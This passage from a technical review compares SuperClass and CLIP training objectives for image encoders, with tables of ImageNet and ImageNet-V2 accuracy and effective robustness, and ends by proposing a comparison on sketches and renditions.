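| ResNet-50 | 1.28 billion | 70.3 | 71.9 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 512 million | 75.5 | 76.0 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 512 million | 79.7 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.28 billion | 81.9 | 82.6 | 71.4 | 73.6 |

SuperClass was more accurate in every comparison, although it ignores word order and always separates all the fragments. For zero-shot classification, Huang and colleagues had to freeze its image encoder and train a text encoder to match it, using a contrastive loss. The linear results therefore compare the two ways of training an image encoder more cleanly. They show that CLIP's loss is not necessary for learning well from web captions, but Huang and colleagues did not test either model under distribution shift.

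The closest evidence on distribution shift comes from Feuer and colleagues, who trained classifiers on keyword labels. The classifiers' robustness relative to CLIP depended on both the test set and the training images. Keyword labels worked best on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A, whose filtering favours CLIP, the classifiers did much worse than CLIP regardless of the training data. Keyword labelling also discards every caption that names no ImageNet class, whereas SuperClass learns from every caption.

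In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added the SuperClass loss to CLIP's loss instead of replacing it. They also tested the models on ImageNet-V2. The table's last column uses the same baseline as before.

| Image encoder and images seen | Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 512 million | CLIP | 60.5 | 53.0 | 5.4 |
| | SuperCLIP | 63.5 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
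| ViT-L, 512 million | CLIP | 66.1 | 57.4 | 4.2 |
| | SuperCLIP | 70.1 | 62.5 | 5.1 |
| ViT-L, 12.8 billion | CLIP | 79.0 | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| | SuperCLIP | 80.0 | 72.8 | 4.0 |

The extra supervision from the added loss raised CLIP's accuracy on both test sets of photographs every time, but effective robustness rose once and fell twice, always by less than a point. Fang and colleagues also found that adding words to captions improved accuracy without improving effective robustness.

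Zhao and colleagues also trained both models on long captions written by a language model. When these completely replaced the original short captions, the smaller CLIP model's average zero-shot accuracy on 38 datasets fell from 43.4% to 27.8%, and SuperCLIP's fell from 44.5% to 31.4%. One likely reason is that the short test prompts no longer resembled the training text. When SuperCLIP used short captions for the contrastive loss and long ones for classification, it reached 45.1%, only 0.6 points more than with short captions alone.

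SuperClass and CLIP still need to be compared on sketches and renditions. Both could use linear classifiers trained on ImageNet, as in the DINOv3 comparison, so neither would need a text encoder. If the two did equally well relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the contrastive loss would not be needed to explain how well CLIP's encoder handles drawings. If CLIP did better, the cause would have to be the loss or something SuperClass ignores, such as word order, because both models would be trained on the same images and captions.
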